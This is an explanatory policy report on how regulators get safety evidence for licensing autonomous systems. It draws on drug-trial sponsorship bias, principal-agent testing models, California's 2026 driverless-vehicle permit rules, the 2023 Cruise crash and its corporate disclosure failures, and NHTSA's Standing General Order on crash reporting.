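# Who Generates the Evidence That Regulators Use to License Autonomous AI Systems

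## Who can produce the evidence for a license, and why it matters

A company usually needs a government agency's permission to sell a medicine or run a taxi service, and to get it, the company has to show that what it offers is safe enough. The same now holds for many autonomous AI systems, which act without a person making each decision, such as self-driving cars, models that approve or refuse loans, and programs that renew prescriptions. Agencies rarely have the means to produce evidence of safety themselves. The company owns the system, holds its logs, and employs the people who understand it, at salaries that governments seldom match. So agencies usually have to rely on the company's evidence.

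A license, in the broad sense, is any official permission to operate that an agency can refuse or withdraw, including permits, exemptions and approvals. Some licenses cover only a pilot, which is a limited real-world operation that the agency allows partly to learn from it. A regulatory sandbox is a program in which an agency picks firms to test a product under its supervision, often with some rules relaxed. A company may submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

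A list of incidents proves little without exposure data and a human baseline. Exposure data show how much the system was used, such as miles driven or prescriptions handled. Ten crashes in 10,000 miles is a rate 1,000 times higher than ten crashes in 10 million miles. The human baseline is the error or crash rate of people doing the same task under comparable conditions. Often only the company has the exposure data, while the human baseline comes from police, insurers or hospitals, who may count different events.

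The company knows more about its system than the regulator does, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. A regulator that depends on the company for facts can come to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, though people usually associate capture with lobbying or with officials who hope for a job in the industry. An official whose figures all come from the company will see the risks that the company chose to measure, in the company's categories, and can refuse the license only by going against all the data on file.

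### The five tasks

"The company's evidence" covers several jobs, and different people can do them.

| Task | What it settles | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Which events count as failures, and what the system has to beat | The regulator by rule, a standards body, or the company by proposal |
| Running the test | Where, when and on whom the system operates | The company, a paid contractor, the regulator's own testers, or independent researchers |
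| Keeping the record | Which events enter the log, and how the log describes them | The company, a contractor, or an outsider with separate records, such as an insurer |
| Analyzing it | How events become a rate, and which cases drop out | Any of these, if they can get the data |
| Releasing the results | What the public and other researchers see, and when | The company, the regulator, or an independent body with the right to publish |

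Paying for a test is different from controlling it. A company can pay for a test and have no say in it, or control a test that public money partly funds. Medical journals already ask authors to report funding and control separately. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, tells authors to state who funded a trial and exactly what the funder did in its design, conduct, analysis and reporting. One of its model statements comes from a trial with money from the Wellcome Trust and the United Nations AIDS program, whose funders had no role in any of these. Another comes from a trial by the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme, which had a role in all of them.

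Companies that pay for trials tend to keep control of them. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, reviewed the protocols of 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. The sponsor or its contractor was involved in entering data into the study database in all but one trial, where academic authors did it without them.

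### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of what happens when the seller supplies the evidence, because it has thousands of trials and most reports declare who paid. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, covered 75 papers on the subject. Together those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies with industry sponsors reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They could say very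 little about harms, because the ratio of 1.37 came from only four papers and its interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

The two groups of studies looked alike on most standard checks for bias, including random allocation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes. The industry studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Careless methods therefore do not explain the gap, and an agency that audited only the methods would have found little to object to.

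Favorable results in industry-funded trials may have a more innocent explanation. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in, in which case the results reflect sound judgment. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* recounts that Lexchin and colleagues raised this possibility in 2003, along with three others: poor research, unequal doses of the drugs being compared, and unpublished results. The choice of comparison can also affect the outcome. In a sample of 157 trials of biologic drugs, *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found that industry-funded trials more often compared the drug with a placebo or no treatment. That can be a legitimate test, but it is usually easier to pass than a comparison with the treatment patients already get.

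Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, held both the drug and its comparator constant by collecting trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors had tested the same drugs against each other. Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in twelve. With other funders, it came out ahead in one of three trials. Across the sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial (0.17 standard deviations, on a base of 0.35). Oostrom also confirmed that companies test better drugs and pick weaker comparators, so a raw comparison like Cochrane's cannot separate the effects of those choices from any other effects of sponsorship.

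Most of the effect she isolated arose after the trials were over. Trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when she added the unpublished trials. Dosage, trial length and type of patient explained little. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other norms changed in the same years. Of the five tasks, the main problem was in releasing the results, which an inspector at the clinic would not have seen.

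Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials and separated the effect of commercial funding from the effect of the funder's influence over the work. They used a ratio of odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means that the commercial trials exaggerated the benefit. The ratio for commercial funding alone was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), which is no sign of exaggeration. For trials with a high risk that the funder had influenced the work, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. They had planned this split beforehand, which makes the result more credible, but they ask for confirmation because it departs from earlier work. It is the most direct evidence available that an agency should worry less about who funds a trial than about whether the funder controls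 how it is done.

Other findings are less consistent. Among 409 heavily cited trials with industry sponsors, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results favoring the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. The share was 93% when only industry analysts had handled the data and 87% otherwise, a difference that chance could explain. In animal studies of statins, those sponsored by industry found smaller benefits than the rest. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* suggests that companies have less to gain from favorable results in animals because profits depend on the human trials. If so, bias should be worst in the evidence that regulators use to decide on a license.

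### When a company will test a product it knows to be bad

A regulator can also ask which companies its test attracts. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, model licensing as a game. The company knows whether its product works and the regulator does not. The company may pay a cost C to run a trial, and earns a profit R if the product passes. Let α be the false-approval rate, the chance that a product which does not work passes anyway. A company that knows its product is a dud still gains on average by running the trial whenever

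α × R > C.

Suppose a company would make $1 billion if its ineffective product were approved, and the trial costs $20 million. That cost is realistic for a drug. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, cites a median of $21.4 million for industry's phase 3 trials, the large ones that usually precede approval. With a 5% false-approval rate, the company can expect to bring in $50 million, so it runs the trial. It doesn't if the rate is 1%, because the expected return is only $10 million. The break-even rate is the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval (C/R), which is 2% here.

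The consequences for the public can be large. In an example from Bates and colleagues, an effective drug passes 80% of the time, an ineffective one passes 5% of the time, and there are twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one. If all of them enter trials, 56% of the approved drugs do not work. If ineffective drugs pass rarely enough that none enter trials, every approved drug works. A 5% pass rate can be low enough to keep them out when the market is small but not when it is rich.

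Bates and colleagues ran the calculation on simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with trials costing $50 million. Under the usual requirement of two successful trials, a placebo passes about 0.06% of the time, and a company that would earn $1 billion from approval would lose $49 million on average by testing one. Under a much looser protocol, which requires only one success in two trials, the placebo passes 4.94% of the time. The company would then roughly break even on average if approval were worth $1 billion, and gain $444 million if it were worth $10 billion. They describe the loose protocol as an extreme, but point to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved after one trial succeeded and another failed.

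The proposed remedy is to tie the company's profit to the strength of its evidence, measured by an e-value. This is a nonnegative score, computed from the trial data, that averages at most 1 when the product does not work. If the license caps the company's earnings at C times its e-value, where C is the amount it spent, a company whose product does not work gets back on average no more than it spent, however large the market. These contracts, and no others, give the best worst-case outcome for a regulator that has no idea how many applicants know their products do not work. The FDA does not cap profits, so in practice it adjusts α, the significance threshold.

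Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits lawsuits, damage to reputation, insurers who refuse to pay for a doubtful drug, and companies' uncertainty about whether a product fails. The first three make bluffing less attractive than it is in the formula. For company-run evidence, a more important assumption is that the company cannot secretly influence the trial's outcome, so α is whatever the regulator set. A company that chooses the measure after seeing the data can raise α. With five independent measures, each with a 1% false-approval rate, the chance that an ineffective product passes at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. That raises the $10 million expectation to $49 million, which makes the trial the regulator thought it had deterred worth running again.

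Pilots raise a problem that Bates and colleagues do not discuss for AI systems but that can be inferred from their inequality. A drug company normally earns nothing from a drug during its trial, but a robotaxi company may collect fares during a pilot, and a lender collects interest. If the pilot brings in revenue r, net of running costs, the cost of the test falls to C − r. With r at $15 million in the example above, the test costs $5 million and the break-even rate drops from 2% to 0.5%. The 1% test that used to deter the maker of a dud now leaves that maker $5 million ahead on average. Many pilots lose money, and a bad crash can end a company's prospects, so the effect will not appear everywhere. Where it does, regulators need a stricter test than they would for a pilot with no net revenue.

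The mathematics of testing in stages supports this reading. Bates and colleagues add profits taken during a trial to the company's total when they check whether a bluff pays. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, also allow rewards during the trial that the regulator cannot claw back, and let the company stop when it likes. They treat the entry cost as a budget for what duds may earn. With a suitable running score, the probability that a dud ever reaches evidence level a is at most 1/a, so a reward of r at that level uses r/a of the budget. A $20 million budget would cover $100 million at level 10 and a further $1 billion at level 100, since each uses $10 million. Revenue that arrives before any evidence uses the budget dollar for dollar. After $15 million of such revenue, the remaining $5 million would not cover the $1 billion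 until level 200.

### Who decides when the research stops

A company that watches its own results come in can stop testing when they look favorable. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that giving the regulator control to prevent this has a drawback. In its model, a company pays for research, the results are public, and each new result changes how likely everyone thinks the product is to be good. The company gains from any approval, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

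Suppose first that the company decides when to stop its research and makes a single request for approval. It stops as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the regulator to approve the product. If approving a bad product does nine times as much harm as approving a good one does good, the regulator approves once it believes the product is 90% likely to be good, so one in ten products approved at that threshold will be bad. When research costs nothing and delay does no harm, society does better if the regulator requires stronger evidence.

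If the regulator can send the company back for more data whenever it likes, as the FDA could after 1938, it will ask for a lot, because it does not pay for the research. Companies foresee this and abandon doubtful products earlier, including some good ones. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the regulator commits to a standard before research begins, which they liken to American drug approval after 1962. The regulator then picks a more lenient standard than it would insist on afterwards, so that companies keep researching.

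When research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, the ranking changes again and company control comes out best, because the greater danger is then that good products never arrive. That conclusion counts the company's profit as part of social welfare and assumes that the company cannot hide or distort its results. If the company kept them private, the regulator would at least have to be able to verify what it disclosed and know how long the research had lasted. A company that keeps the only log of its tests may not meet that condition. The case for a standard fixed in advance is more robust, because in the model such a standard does better than open-ended demands however much research costs.

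### What a clean record can prove

Companies often apply for a license with a record free of failures, and a simple calculation shows how much that is worth. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

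(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a system that completes n trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. If physicians found no failures in the 250 renewals they review in Utah's prescription trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If each of the 50,000 test miles that California requires counts as a trial, a record with no failures is compatible with about one failure every 17,000 miles. To show that a car causes a given kind of accident less than once in 100 million miles, a company would have to drive 300 million miles without one.

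The rule holds only if the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test and every failure is recorded. If the software is updated partway through, or testing moves from dry suburbs to a snowy city, the earlier miles count for less. With 250 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2% if there are no failures and about 1.9% if there is one, so leaving a single failure out of the log can make a system look more than a third safer than the evidence allows.

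## California's driverless car permits and the Cruise crash

California has licensed self-driving cars since 2014. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may run a passenger service with them. The companies do the test driving themselves and send the DMV the results.

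### Three permits

The DMV issues three kinds of permit, which allow a company to test its cars with a trained driver behind the wheel, test them with nobody behind the wheel, or deploy them, which means offering them to the public commercially. The table draws on Autoblog (2014), the current testing rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing.

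| Permit | Since | What the company had to provide at first | What the rules of April 28, 2026 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 2014 | Registration of every car and driver, driver training, $5 million in insurance | A description of the safety case; monthly reports of miles, system failures and hard braking |
| Driverless testing | 2018 | Where and when the cars would run, a plan for dealing with police, a link to a remote operator, protection against cyberattack | 50,000 test miles with a driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles) and an assessment of the results; monthly reports of immobilized cars |
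| Deployment | 2018 | Certification that the cars could obey the rules of the road | A further 50,000 miles (or 500,000) without a driver; crash reports in the federal format |

The 2014 permit mostly concerned the people in the car and its financial backing. For $150, a company could register ten cars and twenty drivers for a year. The fee is now $3,600 for two years, and the company has to explain why its system is safe.

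Since 2026, companies have had to get the permits in order. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 miles before driverless commercial service, and a heavy one needs a million, including 200,000 in California. The 2026 rules also lifted the state's ban on driverless heavy trucks. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reported that the Teamsters union called this "reckless" and promised to fight it in court, while truck developers welcomed the clarity.

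By June 2026, 36 companies held a California permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, while six had received a permit for driverless testing and three for driverless deployment. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Until 2026, the DMV required less data from companies with a deployment permit than from those still testing. Companies with a deployment permit did not have to send the DMV crash reports, though they sent them anyway, and they filed no disengagement reports.

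A company may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them. In the licensing model of Bates and colleagues, pilot revenue makes it cheaper to test a product the company knows to be bad, and the ban on fares removes most of that revenue. A robotaxi company can charge fares only in deployment, when it also needs the Public Utilities Commission's permission. The 2026 rules did not change the Commission's requirements.

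### What 50,000 miles can show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published figures in 2026 that imply about four police-reportable crashes per million miles for human drivers. At that rate an average human would expect 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is

e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

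An average human driver would therefore finish California's test without a crash about 82% of the time. A driver who crashed five times as often would still do so 37% of the time, so finishing without a crash is only weak evidence that a driver is safe.

The rule of three gives the distance that would settle the matter. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than a human, a company with no crashes would need n miles, where

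3/n = 4/1,000,000, so n = 750,000.

The 750,000 miles is fifteen times the minimum. Even a car with half the human crash rate would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a crash. After a single crash, the company would need about 1.2 million miles to support the same claim.

The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence about the software, because a test driver in the car can take over when something goes wrong. A clean record therefore reflects both the driver's performance and the software's.

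The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the 50,000 minimum came from the test data of companies that had already applied for driverless permits and received them. The DMV treats reaching the minimum as a sign that a company has enough experience to apply, not as statistical proof, and then decides case by case on the whole application. The minimum keeps out companies that have barely tested, but it could hardly have excluded many of the earlier applicants, because the DMV based it on the amount of testing they had chosen to do.

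Companies with light vehicles must drive all 50,000 miles in California, because the DMV considers places such as San Francisco unusually complex. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of their first 500,000 miles in other states if they submit the same reports for those miles.

A company can change its software while it accumulates the 50,000 miles. It must state its software version when it applies, but the count doesn't have to restart when the version changes, so many of the miles may come from older software. A company must apply again, with at least 25,000 more miles for a light vehicle, if it wants to make any of seven changes to its driverless testing. These include a new area, road type or vehicle model, different hours, and a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, but not a software update.

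### Why the DMV gave up on disengagement reports

Companies with testing permits filed disengagement reports every year. The idea behind them was that when a test driver can intervene to prevent a crash, the number of interventions should be more informative than the number of crashes. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode either because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.

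The second reason requires judgment. A driver who takes over near a school because a child might run out may have prevented a crash or may have interrupted a car that was coping well. Each company decided which had happened, and companies could judge differently. They also tested in different places. Suppose one company tests on wide suburban roads and reports ten disengagements in 100,000 miles, while another tests in downtown San Francisco, tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and reports a hundred over the same distance. The second company looks ten times worse, even though its car may be better. Ranking companies by this number also gives them a reason to have drivers wait longer before taking over, or to test on quiet roads.

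People still used the numbers for comparisons because they had little else. *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* (Hawkins, 2020) described them as a reminder of how few ways there were to measure the cars' success.

The California DMV first considered asking for more disengagement data, which the industry collectively opposed. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency accepts the companies' argument that the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and were little help in assessing safety. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the self-driving mode, but the rule's wording was narrower. This suggests that even the DMV, which collected the reports, could not be sure what companies had been counting.

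In their place, companies with test drivers now report system failures. A "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", the full name, is a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Each time a test driver takes over because of one, the company must report the time, the place and the cause in plain language, even if its simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened.

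The new measure is cleaner, but it still depends on the company's judgment. If a car misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver grabs the wheel while the sensors and computers are working as designed, one company might call this a malfunction and another might call it a precaution. Only the second company would leave the event out of its report, and the DMV would have no separate count to compare with that report. The industry proposed the new measure as a replacement, and may well have been right that it is better. But a regulator that accepts the regulated party's choice of measure still needs a way to check what it leaves out. The DMV's main way is its power to ask for more information about an event it has heard of.

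### Stopped cars, hard braking and police notices

For years, the most visible problem with driverless cars in San Francisco was that they stopped in the road and stayed there. The DMV did not require reports of these stops. According to the California State Assembly, it learned of them only through social media and news reports.

In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially across the city, citing a series of 911 calls about blocked traffic and erratic driving. Some of the cars had stopped for minutes and others for hours. The Authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most happened late at night, when few people were around, and many witnesses would not think of calling 911. Only the companies had figures for the stops that nobody reported.

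Companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations" every month, including how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and how someone got it moving. A stop counts as an immobilization only if it happens in a traffic lane, the car cannot continue driving, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, either at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off by itself does not seem to qualify.

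During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The cars eventually finished their trips and went back to their depot. On a strict reading of the definition, many of those stops might not be reportable if they happened today.

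The definition of hard braking leaves less to opinion. A company with a testing permit reports every time a car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. A computer can find these events in the log without anyone judging whether they mattered. The interest in braking comes from the crash record. In a study cited in the Assembly's briefing, 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which are more likely when a car brakes for no good reason.

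Even so, the rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, which leaves out slower city streets. The DMV had also planned to make companies explain what caused each event and what they had done about it, but it dropped that requirement after companies objected to the labor involved. It will therefore know that a car braked hard and what object the system registered, but it will have to ask the company about the causes and any corrective action.

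The most useful addition may be the mileage reporting requirement. Companies with testing permits now report every month how many miles each car drove in self-driving mode, with and without a driver, and companies with deployment permits must report their mileage too. The DMV therefore gets its exposure data without waiting for a yearly report.

Police officers are a possible source of evidence from outside the company. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked it as urgent. The DMV therefore gets the officer's notice from the company it concerns, and if the notice goes missing, the DMV may never learn that it existed.

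The one exception is when an officer issues a notice without stopping the car, in which case the police must send copies to both the DMV and the manufacturer within 72 hours. The Assembly's briefing omits this exception and incorrectly states that police do not have to send the DMV anything. The simplest fix would be to apply the same procedure to traffic stops. Another weakness, which the briefing correctly identifies, is that the notices carry no set penalty.

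### The safety case and who checks it

Every applicant must now describe its safety case under 14 headings, including system design, test results, cybersecurity, remote operation and what happens after a crash. California can refuse a permit based on what the applicant submits. Federal regulators have long invited companies to publish safety assessments, but these are voluntary and tend to be general descriptions that nobody approves.

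However, the company submits only a description. The DMV decided not to ask for all the underlying evidence, which it said could be "highly technical and voluminous". It also doesn't prescribe a single safety standard, because it recognizes none that covers everything, so the company states which standards and methods it used. An earlier draft would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. The DMV removed that requirement after companies objected that nobody could tell which changes were material, but it can still formally request an updated description.

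The DMV may bring in outside experts to review a safety case. They work under confidentiality agreements, which is reasonable where trade secrets are involved but means the public will not usually see their findings. The company also marks the parts of its application that it regards as confidential and supplies a redacted version, which the DMV may release under the state's public records law. For a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. The DMV's decision therefore depends heavily on how many experts it hires and how much of the underlying evidence they ask to see.

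California divides the five tasks unevenly. The DMV chooses the measures, with heavy input from the industry. The company runs the test, keeps the record and does the first analysis, and it pays for all three. The DMV reviews that analysis and shares control over release with the company, which proposes the redactions. This arrangement is weakest when only the company has recorded an event, as happened in October 2023.

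### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was one of the three companies with a permit for driverless deployment. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to expand its commercial service in San Francisco to all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no milder penalty. It had used those powers against only one company, Pony.ai, which lost its driverless permit after a test car hit a road divider in 2021. The DMV negotiated with Cruise instead, and the company agreed to halve its fleet.

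On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet, and she was seriously injured. Cruise explained, in an account reproduced by TipRanks, that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so tried to pull over with the woman underneath.

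Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise later acknowledged that more than 100 employees, including people who gave the briefings, had heard of it before the company met officials that day. The company met the mayor's office, the DMV, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and other officials. It meant to play the full video of the crash at each meeting, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reported that the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself".

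Internet problems interfered with the video in all but one of the meetings, according to Luu, a software engineer who summarized the investigation that followed. Cruise sent the full video to regulators over the following weeks. Journalists saw a shorter version that left out the dragging, and Cruise did not correct its press statement once it knew more. The two written reports that Cruise filed with NHTSA in the first ten days also did not mention the dragging.

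The DMV and Cruise disagree about what the agency saw. According to the DMV, the video it watched showed only part of the crash, Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again, and the agency learned of the dragging from another government body. Cruise's employees maintained that they had played the whole clip. On either account, the Cruise employees on the call already knew how the woman had been so badly hurt, but an official who wanted to know had to work it out from a video played over a poor connection.

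On October 24, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) noted that the Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong, and Cruise published the firm's 195-page report in January 2024. The firm blamed the suspension on a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff, as the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* recounts, and found that they had been fixated on correcting early news stories that blamed the Cruise car rather than the hit-and-run driver. But it found that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators, and that employees had tried in good faith to show the full video, with mixed success. Cruise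 accepted the conclusions and said that it "fell woefully short" of its own expectations, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the law firm had two clients, Cruise and its parent company, GM. Its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length, but it omits GM's and covers almost none of the contact between the two companies. An investigation can be candid about the company that pays for it, as this one was about Cruise. But the clients also decided what the firm would investigate, and the report left GM largely unexamined.

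The law firm's finding on intent did not hold for long. Smart Cities Dive, covering the report's release, mentioned that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened their own investigations. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports, and the Public Utilities Commission had imposed one of $112,500. The law firm had limited its conclusion to the evidence it had seen, but its January 2024 report still gave a more favorable picture of Cruise than the one prosecutors established within the year.

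The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a GM subsidiary. Losing the license mattered far more. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and GM stopped funding the service and closed it.

### Would the 2026 rules have made a difference?

The new mileage minimum would not have kept Cruise from getting a driverless permit, because the DMV derived the minimum from the records of companies that already had one, including Cruise. The safety case might have helped, since companies must now describe how they handle the aftermath of a crash, and a reader could have asked what the car does if a person is underneath it. But the car pulled over because it had misread the collision, and a description of the correct procedure would not necessarily have exposed that error.

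The monthly reports would not have included the failure either, because the testing rules count system failures only when a test driver takes over, and the Cruise car had no driver.

The stronger crash reporting rules seem more promising, but they leave gaps that matter in a crash like Cruise's. The DMV now receives the full report that companies must file under the federal Standing General Order, but in October 2023 that would have given it the same incomplete account that NHTSA got. Test cars must also record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years in a form that nobody can alter. The 20 feet of dragging, the most important part of the Cruise crash, came after the collision, so a car could comply fully without preserving any data from it. The DMV can ask for other video and data if they exist, but it would be safer to require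 cars to keep recording until they come to a final stop.

Of the provisions in the 2026 rules, the DMV's power to ask formal questions is the most likely to have changed events. The DMV can send a company a Request for Information about a crash, and the company must supply everything the agency asks for, including a full description and video. A company that does not respond in time can lose its permit. A written request on October 3 for the complete video file and an account of every movement the car made would have made it hard for Cruise to rely on a bad connection. Cruise would have had to disclose the dragging or put a false answer in writing. The request would not have prevented the woman's injuries, but it could have saved the DMV much of the three weeks between the crash and the suspension.

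The DMV can now also impose graduated restrictions. It can shrink a fleet, limit the hours, areas or weather in which it operates, or require a person in the car. With these powers, the DMV could have ordered the cut in Cruise's fleet in August 2023 instead of negotiating it, and could also have put test drivers back in the cars. A driver might have kept the car still after the first impact. But the DMV might not have required drivers in response to blocked streets and a collision with a fire truck, because it had seen no sign that the cars would behave dangerously after hitting someone.

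All these powers work better when the DMV has a reason to use them, and in 2023 another government body gave it one. The new rules let the DMV issue a Preliminary Information Notice, an initial, quicker demand for facts, on grounds that include credible reports from other agencies, the public and publicly accessible platforms. A tip like the one it received about Cruise would now entitle it to ask the company about every incident of the same kind.

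## Federal crash reporting in the United States

Companies file federal crash reports under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, issued in June 2021. They now also send these reports to California. The order requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is driving a car or helping to drive it. It is not tied to a license. NHTSA reads the reports for signs of a safety defect, and if it finds a defect, it can have the vehicles fixed or taken off the road. Companies keep the logs and video unless NHTSA asks for them.

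Before 2021, NHTSA had much less information about crashes. Under its older early-warning rules, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers reported only once a quarter. They had to report a death only if someone had alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify which cars had automated driving. Companies that operated such cars but did not make them usually had no duty to report.

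### Who reports, and when

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it and formally serves. There were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order. Some make or run automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a Waymo robotaxi. Others make Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Level 2 systems are not autonomous, but the reports about them show some of the order's weaknesses most clearly.

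NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This includes crashes in which the company's car hit nothing but braked in a way that made two other vehicles collide. A crash must be reported only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the system handed control back at the last moment.

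NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, in 2023 and in April 2025. Its definition of a crash has stayed much the same. The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, reduced what companies must report and gave them more time to report it.

| Event | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
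| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Same, if the crash involved one | Within five days, if a vehicle struck one |
| Airbag deployment | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | Within five days, but only for automated driving systems |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
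| Month with no crashes | Report saying so | No report |
| Crash involving several companies | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, about 1% of that maximum. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) records that the agency opened an audit of Tesla on August 19, 2025, over crash reports the company had filed months late.

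### Why NHTSA narrowed the order

The order's future was uncertain in late 2024. *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), a statement by the product-testing and advocacy nonprofit Consumer Reports, cites a Reuters story that one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended scrapping the order. NHTSA kept it and argued that a smaller order would do the same job.

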